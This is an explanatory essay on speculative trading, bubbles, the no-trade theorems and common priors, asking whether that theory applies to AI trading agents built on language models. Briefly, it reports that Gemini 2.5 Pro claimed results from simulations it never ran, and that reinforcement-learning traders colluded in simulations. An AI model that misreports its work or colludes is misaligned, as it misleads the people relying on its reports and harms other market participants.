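# Speculative trading and bubbles among AI agents with different priors

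## What are priors, speculation and bubbles, and in what sense does an AI agent have a prior?

Speculative traders buy and sell assets expecting to profit because they see the future differently from the people they trade with. Economists have written about speculative trading since at least the 1930s. In their theory, traders who started with the same beliefs but have since heard different news should be reluctant to bet against each other, while traders who started with different beliefs should be willing to. When traders with different starting beliefs trade, they can push the price of an asset above what any of them thinks it is worth.

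Economists developed this theory for people, but some traders are now AI agents. These are programs that can look things up, keep notes and place orders, and they are usually built on a large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to generate more text). Whether the theory applies to them depends on whether they have anything like starting beliefs, and whether those beliefs differ between agents. A market of AI agents could also go wrong without any disagreement, if the agents all run on similar models and make the same mistake at the same time. Disagreement and shared mistakes can look alike from outside, since both may cause violent price swings.

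### One asset, two traders

Suppose an asset will pay 100 next month if a drug passes its trial and nothing if it fails. Ana and Ben both think the chances are even, so each values the asset at 50 (leaving aside interest and any dislike of risk). Ana then sees a favourable laboratory report, of a kind that is right 80% of the time whether the drug goes on to pass or fail. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, her probability that the drug will pass rises to 80%, and she now values the asset at 80. Ben has not seen the report and stays at 50. They differ only because Ana has private information, meaning something that one trader knows and the other does not. Once she shows Ben the report, he also values the asset at 80 and they no longer disagree.

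Now suppose that nobody has a private report. Ana and Ben know the same facts, but Ana thinks the drug has a 60% chance and Ben thinks 50%. They disagree because they have different priors, the probabilities a person assigns before receiving their particular information. If the laboratory report becomes public, and both trust it as much as before, Ana moves to 86% and Ben to 80%. The shared evidence reduces their disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

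Ben should also interpret an offer from Ana differently in the two situations. If she may have private information, her eagerness to buy warns him that the asset may be worth more than he thinks. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994) summarizes the no-trade theorems as showing that new information alone will not lead to trade between people with the same prior. If Ben knows that Ana has seen nothing he hasn't, he can only conclude that she is wrong, and he will happily sell to her at 55. Each then expects to gain 5, but the asset pays the same amount whoever holds it, so one can gain only what the other loses.

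Much of economics rules out this second situation by assumption. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* describes the common prior assumption and the "Harsanyi doctrine" behind it, which holds that people without information would all assign the same probabilities, so every difference in belief comes from a difference in information. Morris (2008), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that tastes are personal but do not, in practice, accept that probabilities are. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argues for letting priors differ because rationality requires people to update by Bayes' rule, and arguably not to rule out the truth from the start, but does not tell them which prior to start with, especially when they face something with no track record. On this view, Ana and Ben may both be rational.

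### Value, short sales and bubbles

The fundamental value of an asset is the expected value of what it will pay its holder, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. A 60% chance of 100 a year from today is worth about 57 if the interest rate is 5%. People who share all their beliefs agree on this number, but traders with different priors each have their own, so talking about *the* fundamental value makes sense only if somebody knows the true odds.

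Ana's purchase at 55 is a speculative trade in the broad sense because it happens only because the parties expect different payoffs or resale prices. A farmer who sells next year's wheat in advance to get rid of the risk is not speculating in this sense, and neither is a pensioner who sells shares to pay for a new roof.

Ben could sell to Ana because he owned the asset. If he owns none, he needs a short sale: he borrows the asset, sells it at 55, and must later give back an asset of the same kind or what it paid. If the drug fails, he keeps the 55. If it passes, he owes 100 and loses 45. By his own odds he gains 5 on average, the same as before. Short selling is harder in practice, because the seller has to find a broker willing to lend the shares and must post substantial collateral, as Werner (2026) points out in *Understanding Speculative Bubbles*. Where lending is scarce or the rules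 forbid short selling, a pessimist who doesn't own the asset can only stay out of the market, so the price doesn't reflect the pessimist's opinion.

In everyday use, a bubble is a price that shoots up and then collapses. Economists mostly define it as a price above fundamental value, whether or not a crash follows. *Why Bubbles Occur* illustrates why with work by Greenwood and colleagues, who searched American data from 1928 to 2012 and found 40 industry booms in which share prices had at least doubled in two years. Prices then fell by 40% or more within two years in 21 of them and kept rising in the other 19, so a boom alone is poor evidence of overpricing. For markets where traders have different priors, and so different fundamental values, Werner uses a stricter definition, under which the price must exceed what *every* trader would pay if they had to hold the asset forever.

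People might pay such a price because they can resell the asset. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, define speculative behaviour, more narrowly than the broad sense above, as a willingness to pay more for a stock because one has the right to sell it again. In the earlier example, Ana values the asset at 60 and Ben values it at 50. Imagine that public news is due next week, and both think it equally likely to be good or bad but disagree about how much it will matter. Good news would raise Ana's valuation to 70 and Ben's to 90, while bad news would lower them to 50 and 10. Ana can plan to buy today, sell at 90 if the news is good (assuming there are enough people like Ben to bid the price up that far), and keep the asset, then worth 50 to her, if the news is bad. This plan is worth 70 on average, so she would pay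 up to 70 today for something she values at 60 and Ben values at 50. Any price between 60 and 70 is a bubble in Werner's sense, even though neither of them is confused. The extra 10 is the value of Ana's resale option. It would shrink if people like Ana could freely sell short to people like Ben after good news, because their selling would pull the price below 90. Harrison and Kreps forbid short sales in their model.

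A prior includes both a current estimate and a view about how to interpret future evidence. Two traders who quote the same price today may therefore have quite different priors, which may become apparent only when new evidence arrives and their prices diverge.

### What could count as an AI trader's prior

A language model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to any given text. They normally stay fixed while the model is in use, but the probabilities it produces change with the input text. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) accordingly treats a model's beliefs as changing from answer to answer while the weights stay fixed. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, draw a related distinction between the model, which is the weights alone, and the instance, which is the weights together with a particular input text.

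Each trader is an instance of a model. When the market opens, the agent consists of its weights, its owner's instructions, any memory from earlier sessions and any data it has already retrieved, all of which shape the first price it would accept. If we treat the market's opening as the starting point, these together make up the agent's prior, and anything that arrives later is information. Agents running on the same model can therefore have different priors because their owners wrote different instructions, and agents running on different models may have nearly the same prior. Researchers have had to measure how similar different models actually are.

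That starting point is a choice, though, and the example of Ana and Ben suggests a stricter test, which is to ask which differences would remain if the agents showed each other everything. Differences due to retrieved documents would mostly disappear, since an agent can pass documents on, like Ana's laboratory report. The same goes for a memory file that records past prices. Differences due to an instruction such as "assume that technology shares always recover" would remain, because the instruction is not evidence of anything, and an agent that reads it in another agent's prompt has no reason to adopt it. Differences in weights would also remain. This test can't be run on people, because nobody can list everything they know, but an experimenter can come close to running it on language models by giving two models the same text and comparing their answers.

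In trading, a difference in weights works like a difference in priors, because what matters is the disagreement that remains after the agents have exchanged all the information they can. A defender of the Harsanyi doctrine might object that weights only reflect training data, which is also information, so two models really differ only in their training data. This is partly right, but models also differ in design and training method. Even where the data explains the whole difference, no agent can hand over its training data during a trade.

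Some AI traders use reinforcement learning and contain no language model. Such a trader learns by trial and error, in a simulation or on past prices, which orders earn the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns the current state of the market into an order. The trader doesn't output probabilities, so the nearest thing to a prior is the policy and the training history that produced it, and an observer has to infer which beliefs would make its orders sensible. If learning stops once trading begins, the trader resembles the investors in Harrison and Kreps's numerical example, who are so sure of their odds that no amount of data will change them. Inferring beliefs from orders can also mislead when traders collude, as reinforcement-learning traders did in simulations by Dou and colleagues, cited by Galanis (2026) in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. A colluding trader's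 orders reflect what it has learned about its rivals' responses as much as any estimate of what the asset will pay.

### Where the comparison strains

The theory assumes that Ana's 60% stays the same however she is asked about it. Language models often violate this assumption. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, an agent that would pay 60 for an asset worth 100 if the drug passes, and 50 for one worth 100 if it fails, would pay 110 for a guaranteed 100. When each question was in a separate chat, the answers were contradictory in more than half of the tests for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When related questions were in one chat, where the model could see its earlier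 answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that consults its model afresh for every order may therefore in effect disagree with itself, which puts it in a worse position than one that keeps a written record of its beliefs.

Updating shows a similar pattern. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found, across five families of models, that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely when they revise their probabilities. Filbry and colleagues found that models that had to answer immediately made large errors, while recent models that could reason first made almost none on problems with an exact solution. On harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. It stopped doing this and came close to the correct answers once the researchers gave it a tool for running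 code.

The best evidence that "belief" is still a fair word comes from Smolin and Wilder. They asked a range of models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. If a model has something like a belief about a case, one hidden number should predict all 16 answers. For highly capable models it largely did. The hidden number ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and for the best models, the probability they gave when asked directly captured over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the same decision was framed as a bet, which would be a drawback in trading. This difference mostly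 disappeared in the strongest models. None of the three fields is a financial market, so the result applies to trading only by analogy.

Even models that pass these tests generate their reasoning partly at random. When Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the final probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model produced. Two copies of one model, with the same instructions and the same data, can therefore enter the market with different probabilities by chance, which is hard to call a difference in priors. Before attributing a 10-point gap between two AI traders to their priors, an experimenter needs to know how far apart two runs of the same trader would be.

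### How far AI agents trade today

Ordinary investors can already let an AI agent trade for them. On 27 May 2026 the American retail broker Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents, in a test version limited to shares. The agent works in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood does not supply or supervise the agents, and it warns that they may place orders without the customer's direct input and may be hard to stop in real time. SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026) counted Robinhood among the first mainstream consumer finance brands to give outside agents authorized access. *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments* (Kirui, 2026) also mentions Liquid, a platform that puts trading inside chat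 interfaces such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because Robinhood's customers bring their own agents, the agents' priors come from the models the customers choose and the instructions they write.

Professional investors seem more cautious. Sheng and colleagues, cited by Galanis, find that hedge funds that adopt generative AI earn abnormal returns (returns beyond what their exposure to risk would explain) 2% to 4% a year higher than funds that do not. But a fund can adopt generative AI just to summarise company filings for a human manager, so the figure is weak evidence of how many orders an AI decides on. In November 2026, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders expect to keep their jobs for a while yet, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. The same month, in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side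 Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the investment firm Acadian, discussed how AI-driven execution works alongside human oversight. Execution means carrying out a trade at a good price after somebody has decided to make it, and a program can do that well without any view of what the asset is worth.

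## Why would rational traders who share a prior refuse to speculate?

Ben has reason to distrust an offer from Ana when he thinks she may know something he doesn't. Between 1976 and 1982, economists showed that if traders share a prior and draw every correct conclusion from each other's behaviour, private information gives them no reason to trade, however much of it they have.

### Why people with the same prior cannot agree to disagree

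The argument starts with Aumann's (1976) proof, in *Agreeing to Disagree*, that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have quite different evidence and neither shows it to the other.

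Aumann describes evidence by listing every way the world could be and calling each one a state. A person's information sorts the states into groups, which together form a partition. The person learns which group contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that group apart. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, and the version below adds Ana, Ben and an asset. The true state is 1.

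| State | Asset pays | Ana can tell that the state is | Ben can tell that the state is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 or 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 3 or 4 | 4 |

Ana values the asset at 50 and Ben values it at 33, and each knows the other's valuation. Ben knows Ana's because it is 50 in every state, and Ana can infer Ben's from her own information. But Ben's valuation is not common knowledge. He cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Ana could not rule out state 4, where he would value the asset at 100. So the theorem does not yet apply, and their valuations can differ.

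Ana and Ben now announce their valuations in turn. Ana says 50, from which Ben learns nothing. Ben says 33, which rules out state 4. Ana had already ruled out that state, so she says 50 again. Ben can now rule out state 3, because in that state Ana would have learned from his 33 that the asset was worthless and would have said 0. He therefore raises his valuation to 50.

The proof of the theorem starts with C, the smallest set of states that contains the truth and is common knowledge. C consists of whole groups from Ana's partition. If her probability for the event is common knowledge, it must be the same in each of those groups. The event's probability across C is an average of her probabilities in the groups, so it equals that same number. C also consists of whole groups from Ben's partition, so if his probability is common knowledge, it too equals the event's probability across C. Under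 a shared prior the event has only one probability in C, so Ana's and Ben's numbers match. In the example, before anyone speaks, C contains all four states. Ben's valuation is 33 in three of them and 100 in the fourth, which averages to Ana's 50.

### How long agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that taking turns in this way always ends in agreement, provided each person's partition has finitely many groups. They also showed that, for any number n, two people can repeat their conflicting probabilities unchanged for n − 1 steps and then agree.

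The figure they agree on can also be a poor estimate. Suppose an asset pays 100 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, and Ana has seen one coin and Ben the other. Both keep saying 50, although their two observations together determine what the asset pays. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare, and that a single step almost always brings people to the figure they would have reached by pooling their evidence.

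Four decades later, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that any finite sequence of announced probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation between two people with a common prior, unless one claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, the two people agree on 25% through four announcements and then both jump to 75%. So an observer who watches two traders disagree can't conclude from their announcements alone that their priors differ.

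*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that honest people with a common prior can approximately agree without an impractically long conversation, contrary to what Aaronson expected. If two such people take turns announcing their estimates, they will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how much each person knows. They need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points with 75% probability, and at most 1,000 to get within 10 points with 90% probability.

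Aaronson's proof tracks the average squared value of their estimates, which lie between 0 and 1. As long as they have at least a δ chance of disagreeing by more than ε, each message raises that average by more than δε², and the average can never exceed 1. They can also reach agreement if each person says only whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to what an eavesdropper would guess from the conversation so far, but his upper limit on the number of messages is then about 3,000 times larger. The formula covers only the number of messages, not the computing that each person must do between them.

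Traders usually reveal what they want to do rather than a probability, which may slow agreement. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who announce which action they expect to be best may exchange arbitrarily many bits, even on problems that a better-designed conversation would settle with few.

Aaronson also points out that if Ben puts the chance of something at 5% and Ana replies that it is 90%, Ana should expect Ben's next estimate to be 90% on average. Hardly anyone would recognize this from real arguments. It follows because Ben will then have both his own evidence and whatever he can learn from her figure, and she has no reason to expect his evidence to move his estimate up rather than down.

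### Why an offer to trade is bad news

The same reasoning applies to bets, because a bet is a disagreement with money at stake. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, imagines a seminar speaker who states a proposition and is willing to bet that it is true. Listeners who know nothing about it will decline, because the speaker has studied the subject. Only listeners who have thought of a counterexample will want to bet, so the speaker should not bet with anyone who accepts.

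*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives an example of a bet where the trap is harder to see. To adapt it to the drug trial, suppose a laboratory test has five possible results. Ben will pay Ana 1 if the drug passes, and she will pay him 1 if it fails. The table gives the probability of each combination of test result and trial outcome.

| Test result | Drug passes | Drug fails | Ana can tell that the result is | Ben can tell that the result is |
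|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The result is 3. Ana's own evidence gives her a two-in-three chance of winning, and Ben's gives him the same chance. They bet if neither asks why the other is willing. They also bet if each thinks only one step ahead. Ana works out that Ben's own evidence would favour the bet whether the result was 3 or 4, so she learns nothing from his acceptance.

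Ana and Ben lose their reason to bet once they think further. If the result had been 1, Ben would have known it and refused, because the drug would probably pass. So if Ana had seen "1 or 2" and Ben had accepted, she would have known that the result was 2, which gives her only a one-in-four chance, and she would have refused. By the same logic, Ben would have refused if he had seen "4 or 5". Ana has in fact seen "3 or 4", so Ben accepts only if the result is 3, where the chances are even. Each of them therefore has an even chance of winning if the other accepts, instead of two in three. If they dislike risk even slightly, both refuse.

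Milgrom and Stokey's theorem covers any number of traders and any way of organizing the market. It assumes that the traders start from an efficient allocation, meaning that, given their beliefs before receiving private information, no further trade could make one of them better off without making another worse off. It also assumes that none of them enjoys risk and that their beliefs are concordant, meaning that they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the drug were going to pass and how likely it would be if the drug were going to fail. Under these assumptions, if it is common knowledge that everyone accepts a proposed trade, nobody gains from it, and traders who strictly dislike risk will not trade at all.

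Milgrom and Stokey prove this by contradiction. Suppose everyone accepted a trade after the private information arrived, and somebody gained from it. Their acceptance would be common knowledge, so they could have signed a contract beforehand to make that trade in those circumstances. The contract would have improved on the starting allocation, which contradicts the assumption that no improvement was possible. The private information does not matter because the traders could already have agreed to any trade it would justify.

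Concordant beliefs are a weaker requirement than a common prior. Ana starts at 60% and Ben at 50%, but their beliefs are concordant because they trust the laboratory report equally. They would bet on the drug at first, but the report would then give them no reason to bet again, though it would still move the price. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in prices reveals everything the traders jointly know, so a trader who has seen that change no longer needs their own private information.

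### Why a chain of resales cannot support a bubble

If the market has a known last day, rational traders can't expect to profit by reselling at a higher price. Nobody will overpay on the last day, so nobody will overpay on the day before, and so on back to the start.

Tirole shows that a bubble can grow when trading has no last day. Suppose a stock pays 1 every year and traders value money a year away at half its face value, so all future payments are worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 today. Ana and Ben sell the stock back and forth at prices of 2, 3, 5 and 9 in successive years. Someone who buys at 2 will have a payment of 1 and a stock worth 3 next year, a total of 4, which is worth 2 today. Every buyer who looks one year ahead therefore breaks even, while the bubble, the part of the price above 1, doubles each year.

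The plan fails once they look further ahead. Ana, the stock's first owner, can guarantee herself 2 by selling and never buying back. Ben can guarantee himself at least 0 by buying at 2, selling at 3 and leaving. Those gains add up to at least 2, but the stock's payments are worth only 1, so they can't both succeed. Whoever sells and quits leaves the other holding an overpriced stock. Tirole proves that with finitely many traders who share a prior and plan over the whole future, the price equals every trader's own valuation, whether or not they can sell short. Harrison and Kreps got a bubble with only a few groups of investors because they gave the groups different priors.

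The proof no longer works if new traders keep arriving forever, as with successive generations of savers, because everyone may then find a buyer. Tirole thought that stamps, coins, paintings and diamonds seemed to sell consistently above their fundamental value. *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* (1997) later studied such exceptions in a more general setting and concluded that the conditions for them are relatively fragile.

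### What happens without each assumption

The no-trade results depend on a common prior (or at least concordant beliefs), common knowledge of rationality, correct inference, and traders having no other reason to trade.

Without a common prior, the traders' expected gains no longer have to cancel out, so both sides of a sale can expect to profit. Sharing a prior may not be enough to prevent such trades. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual argument for common priors supports only the claim that people update from the same prior, not that they know what that prior is. But different priors do not guarantee trade either. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, considers a market where it is common knowledge that one trader always knows what the asset is worth. The other traders, whatever their priors, will refuse that trader's orders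 because they know the trader's valuation is correct.

Rational traders may still bet when their rationality is not common knowledge, as the laboratory bet shows. Ana and Ben each know that the other accepts and have thought about why, but they still bet if they stop reasoning after one step. Small doubts may be enough, since in some models rational traders who are nearly sure that the others are rational still trade arbitrarily large amounts. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* notes, however, that Nash equilibrium, in which each trader correctly anticipates the others' strategies, can replace common knowledge in the argument. Doubts about rationality therefore lead to trade only where traders also mispredict one another.

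Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, works out which errors in processing information make speculation possible. Some errors do not. With others, people still cannot agree to disagree, but they can knowingly bet against each other.

Tirole describes an example from the economist David Kreps in which a subtle error creates a bubble even though the traders share a prior. Each year Ana and Ben each see a private signal of 0 or 1, and the stock pays the sum of the two signals the next year. Both read the market price correctly. When Ana sees 0 and Ben sees 1, Ben ends up holding the stock at about 1.31, although he would value it at only 1.25 if he had to keep it forever. He overlooks that Ana's unwillingness to hold the stock at that price suggests she has seen a 0.

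People may also trade for other reasons, accepting a slightly unfavourable price in return for safety or the fun of gambling. The theorems also assume that an asset pays the same whoever owns it. If Ana's information would help Ben run a factory better, she may be able to sell him the factory at a price that suits them both.

### Who would pay for information?

Economists usually bring speculation back into the theory by adding people who buy or sell for their own reasons, whatever the price. They call these people liquidity traders when they need cash and noise traders when they act on irrelevant or mistaken grounds. If Ben knows that some sellers are pensioners who need a new roof, an offer to sell is weaker evidence that the asset is overpriced. Informed traders can hide among the pensioners and profit at their expense. Tirole warns against calling liquidity or noise traders irrational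 without a fuller account of why they trade.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that a market may need this noise to function. In their model, anyone can pay to learn part of what an asset will return, while everyone else tries to infer it from the price. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay, since they could learn the same thing from it for free. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing and somebody would find it worthwhile to pay, so neither situation can last. Random changes in the supply of the asset solve the problem, because a high price may then mean either good news or a small supply.

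The model also gives a formula for how much the price reveals:

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here ρ² is the share of the variation in the informed traders' knowledge that the price captures, c is the cost of the information, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the ratio of the variation in the asset that they can learn about to the variation that they can't. If the two are equal (n = 1) and ac is 0.05, the price captures about 89%. The price never captures everything while information costs something. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula because more noise makes information more profitable, so more people pay for it, and the two effects cancel out. Noise does affect how much people trade, and trade shrinks towards zero as noise does.

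Milgrom and Stokey end their paper with a similar worry. They ask why traders would gather information they can't profit from, and how that information gets into prices if informed traders don't trade. They say only a model of how prices form could answer these questions. The blog post *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) replies that the theorem assumes the problem away by supposing that every trader can calculate the equilibrium price.

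### The puzzle of trading volume

If the theorems held literally, prices would still move when news arrived, but people would trade mainly to raise cash, invest savings or get rid of risk. People trade much more than this in real markets, and Galanis argues that differences in information cannot by themselves explain the high volumes. Noise traders can account for some of the extra trading, but they then have to keep losing money to better-informed people, and the models mostly take their orders as given instead of explaining them. Differences in taste don't seem to explain much of the trading either. Grossman and Stiglitz cite earlier work in which Grossman argued that they are not a major factor in the amount of trade in speculative markets.

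Different priors could still explain speculation, but traders who disagree only about the drug's chances would bet once and then stop. To keep trading day after day, they would also have to disagree about what each new piece of evidence means.

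## Do the no-trade results apply to AI agents?

The no-trade theorems assume that traders share a prior, draw every correct conclusion from one another's offers and have unlimited computing power. People don't fully meet any of these conditions, and AI agents may fail to meet them in different ways. Recent experiments measure how well language models infer information from each other's trades. The common-prior assumption is harder to judge for AI agents, because economists have never agreed on why even people should share a prior.

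### Did the agents ever start from the same place?

Aumann defended the common prior by appealing to the Harsanyi doctrine, which John Harsanyi had argued for in 1968. According to Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Aumann went further in 1998 and claimed that common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior, because rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs.

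Apparently sensible people disagree in public all the time, which a common prior would rule out. Morris also objected in 1995 that rationality, as economists normally use the word, doesn't require a common prior. In the lecture slides *Trade and Information* (2009), Morris explained that the assumption makes sense if there was an earlier stage when the traders agreed about everything, including how likely each of them was to receive each piece of news. The economist Faruk Gul replied to Aumann that people never go through such a stage. They have beliefs now, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, and without the earlier stage Gul could see no meaning in the claim that information explains why those beliefs differ.

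Other economists looked for signs of a common prior in people's present beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answered Gul in this way, and Dov Samet found a test that uses a chain of estimates. The chain starts with Ben's valuation of an asset, followed by Ana's estimate of Ben's valuation, then Ben's estimate of Ana's estimate, and so on. In the four-state example used earlier for Aumann's theorem, this chain runs 33, 33, 44, 44, 48, 48 and approaches 50. A chain that starts with Ana's valuation starts at 50 and stays there. If people have a common prior, the chain always approaches the same number, whoever it starts with. If Ana and Ben have no private information and value the asset at 60 and 50, one chain stays at 60 and the other at 50, so they have no common prior.

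Unfortunately, Barton Lipman showed that a common prior is compatible with any finite number of steps in such chains, as long as the traders agree on what is possible. Yossi Feinberg proved that people have a common prior exactly when they can't have common knowledge that they are willing to bet against each other. But Morris points out that using this test in the no-trade theorem makes the theorem circular, because its assumption and its conclusion are then both that traders can't knowingly agree to bet.

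For AI agents, Gul's earlier stage can actually exist. Before they receive instructions or documents, two copies of one model have the same weights and would give the same probabilities, apart from chance. If their owners then give them different documents and nothing else, and the copies update correctly, the common prior assumption is literally true of them. Different instructions would break the assumption, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold between models from rival laboratories. An experimenter can compare the agents directly, without following an endless chain of estimates.

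### Can an agent keep its prior once it knows where it came from?

Suppose Ana and Ben know the same facts about the drug trial, still put the chance of success at 60% and 50%, and start to wonder why they differ. Hanson argues that they can't put it down to luck. He imagines each agent at a time before it had a prior, unsure which one it and everyone else would receive, and calls its beliefs at that time its pre-prior. He then requires the agent's actual prior to be what it would get by updating the pre-prior on the news of who received what:

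q_i(E | p₁, …, p_N) = p_i(E)

Here q_i is agent i's pre-prior, E is any event (such as the drug passing), and p₁ to p_N are the priors that the N agents received. Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality.

It requires Ana's pre-prior to put the drug's chances at 60% given that she received 60% and Ben 50%, and at 50% given that they had received each other's priors. So Ana can't think the drug was equally likely to pass either way. She has to believe that she would have received the lower number only if the drug's prospects had been worse. She also has to believe that once she knows her own number, she can learn nothing more about the drug from Ben's. Ben has to believe the same with the roles reversed, so they disagree about how their priors arose as well as about the drug.

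Hanson applies this to siblings. If a gene made people optimistic, siblings would inherit it at random under Mendel's rules, whether or not optimism was warranted. A sibling who inherited it would then have no good reason to trust her optimism over the pessimism of a sister who didn't.

Copies of one AI model are an even clearer case than siblings. If two copies reach 60% and 50% only because they happened to reason differently, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiments, each could just as easily have reached the other's number, so neither has grounds to prefer its own. Averaging the results of several runs of each would give a better estimate. The same applies to two models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

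Instructions are a harder case. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes a hypothetical AI whose drunk designer set its optimism parameter. A trading agent might similarly learn that its owner told it to expect technology shares to recover because the owner held a lot of them. Pre-rationality would require the agent to discount the instruction, but an obedient agent would keep trading as though the shares were going to recover.

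Each model could believe that its own training produced more accurate priors than a rival laboratory's, since the priors were not assigned by lottery. Hanson allows this kind of disagreement. But a model's forecasting record is evidence that its rivals can also examine, and if one model forecasts better, the other should defer to it. Their priors could then reasonably differ only to the extent that the models disagree about which training methods work, or lack the evidence to tell.

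Hanson's condition may be too strict. A model might sensibly think, "If my developers had trained me on fraudulent share tips, I would believe nonsense." This thought violates pre-rationality because it implies that the model's prior could have been different while the world stayed the same. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the argument as worth careful thought but not clearly right. Hanson reported in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that journals had rejected the paper eight times and that it had only 17 citations after twelve years. Even if he is right, the condition describes how a consistent agent should reason, and a language model can place an order at 60% without considering where that number came from.

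### Which disagreements lead to a bet?

Not every difference in priors leads to trade. In 1994, Morris identified the conditions on traders' beliefs that rule out trade when their priors differ, and found that these conditions depend on how the market works. The laboratory report gives Ana and Ben a new reason to bet if they disagree about how far to trust it, but not if they trust it equally.

In an example of this from Morris's slides, Ana and Ben agree that the drug has an even chance of succeeding in its trial. Only Ana will see a laboratory test, which she thinks is right 75% of the time and Ben thinks is right two-thirds of the time. They agree to bet on whether she can predict the trial's result after seeing the test. Ben will pay her 24 if she is right, and she will pay him 60 if she is wrong.

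- Ana expects to gain ¾ × 24 − ¼ × 60 = 3.
- Ben expects to gain ⅓ × 60 − ⅔ × 24 = 4.

Ben knows that Ana will have information he lacks, and he bets anyway because he thinks she overrates it. She has no reason to mislead him, since predicting the opposite of what the test shows would cost her 39 on average. Two AI models could end up in the same position if they read the same company report but weighted it differently. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds more generally that, when one trader's gain is another's loss and they can write flexible contracts, trade follows the direction of their disagreement, not their private information.

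Private information can still prevent trade. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris considers two people with different priors and different private information. Because each is wary of what the other may know, each will bet for or against an event only at good enough odds, and refuses to bet either way at the odds in between. If their priors differ only slightly, there may be no odds that both will accept.

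### When somebody can tell high from low

In the 2025 paper on verifiable information, Galanis found a condition that prevents a certain kind of trade whatever the traders' priors. One trader must be able to know in some state that the asset is worth less than a certain amount, and in another state that it is worth more. The traders' common knowledge must not rule out either state. The trader need not know which is true in every state, or even in the one that actually occurs.

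Suppose an asset will pay 0, 30, 60 or 90. The table gives two versions of what Ana can find out. Ben's information is the same in both.

| Asset pays | Ana can tell that it pays (version A) | Ana can tell that it pays (version B) | Ben can tell that it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 30 | 0 or 90 | 0 or 60 |
| 30 | 0 or 30 | 30 or 60 | 30 or 90 |
| 60 | 60 or 90 | 30 or 60 | 0 or 60 |
| 90 | 60 or 90 | 0 or 90 | 30 or 90 |

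Version A meets the condition, because Ana always knows whether the asset pays more or less than 45. Whatever her prior, she values it at no more than 30 in the first two rows and at least 60 in the last two. Her valuation would be common knowledge only if it were the same in all four rows, so it can't be common knowledge. Trade in Galanis's sense is therefore impossible, because it requires the traders to have different valuations that are both common knowledge.

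In version B, Ana can never tell whether the payment is high or low. If she thinks the two payments she can't rule out are equally likely, she values the asset at 45 in every row. When Ben knows that the asset pays 0 or 60, he might give 60 a probability of five in six, and when he knows that it pays 30 or 90, he might give 90 a probability of one in three. He then values it at 50 in every row. Neither can learn what the other has seen from the other's valuation, so they can go on disagreeing, and Ben will buy at 47. Yet if they shared what they had seen, they would know what the asset pays. Galanis proves that priors like these exist whenever the condition fails, provided that the asset pays a different amount in every state.

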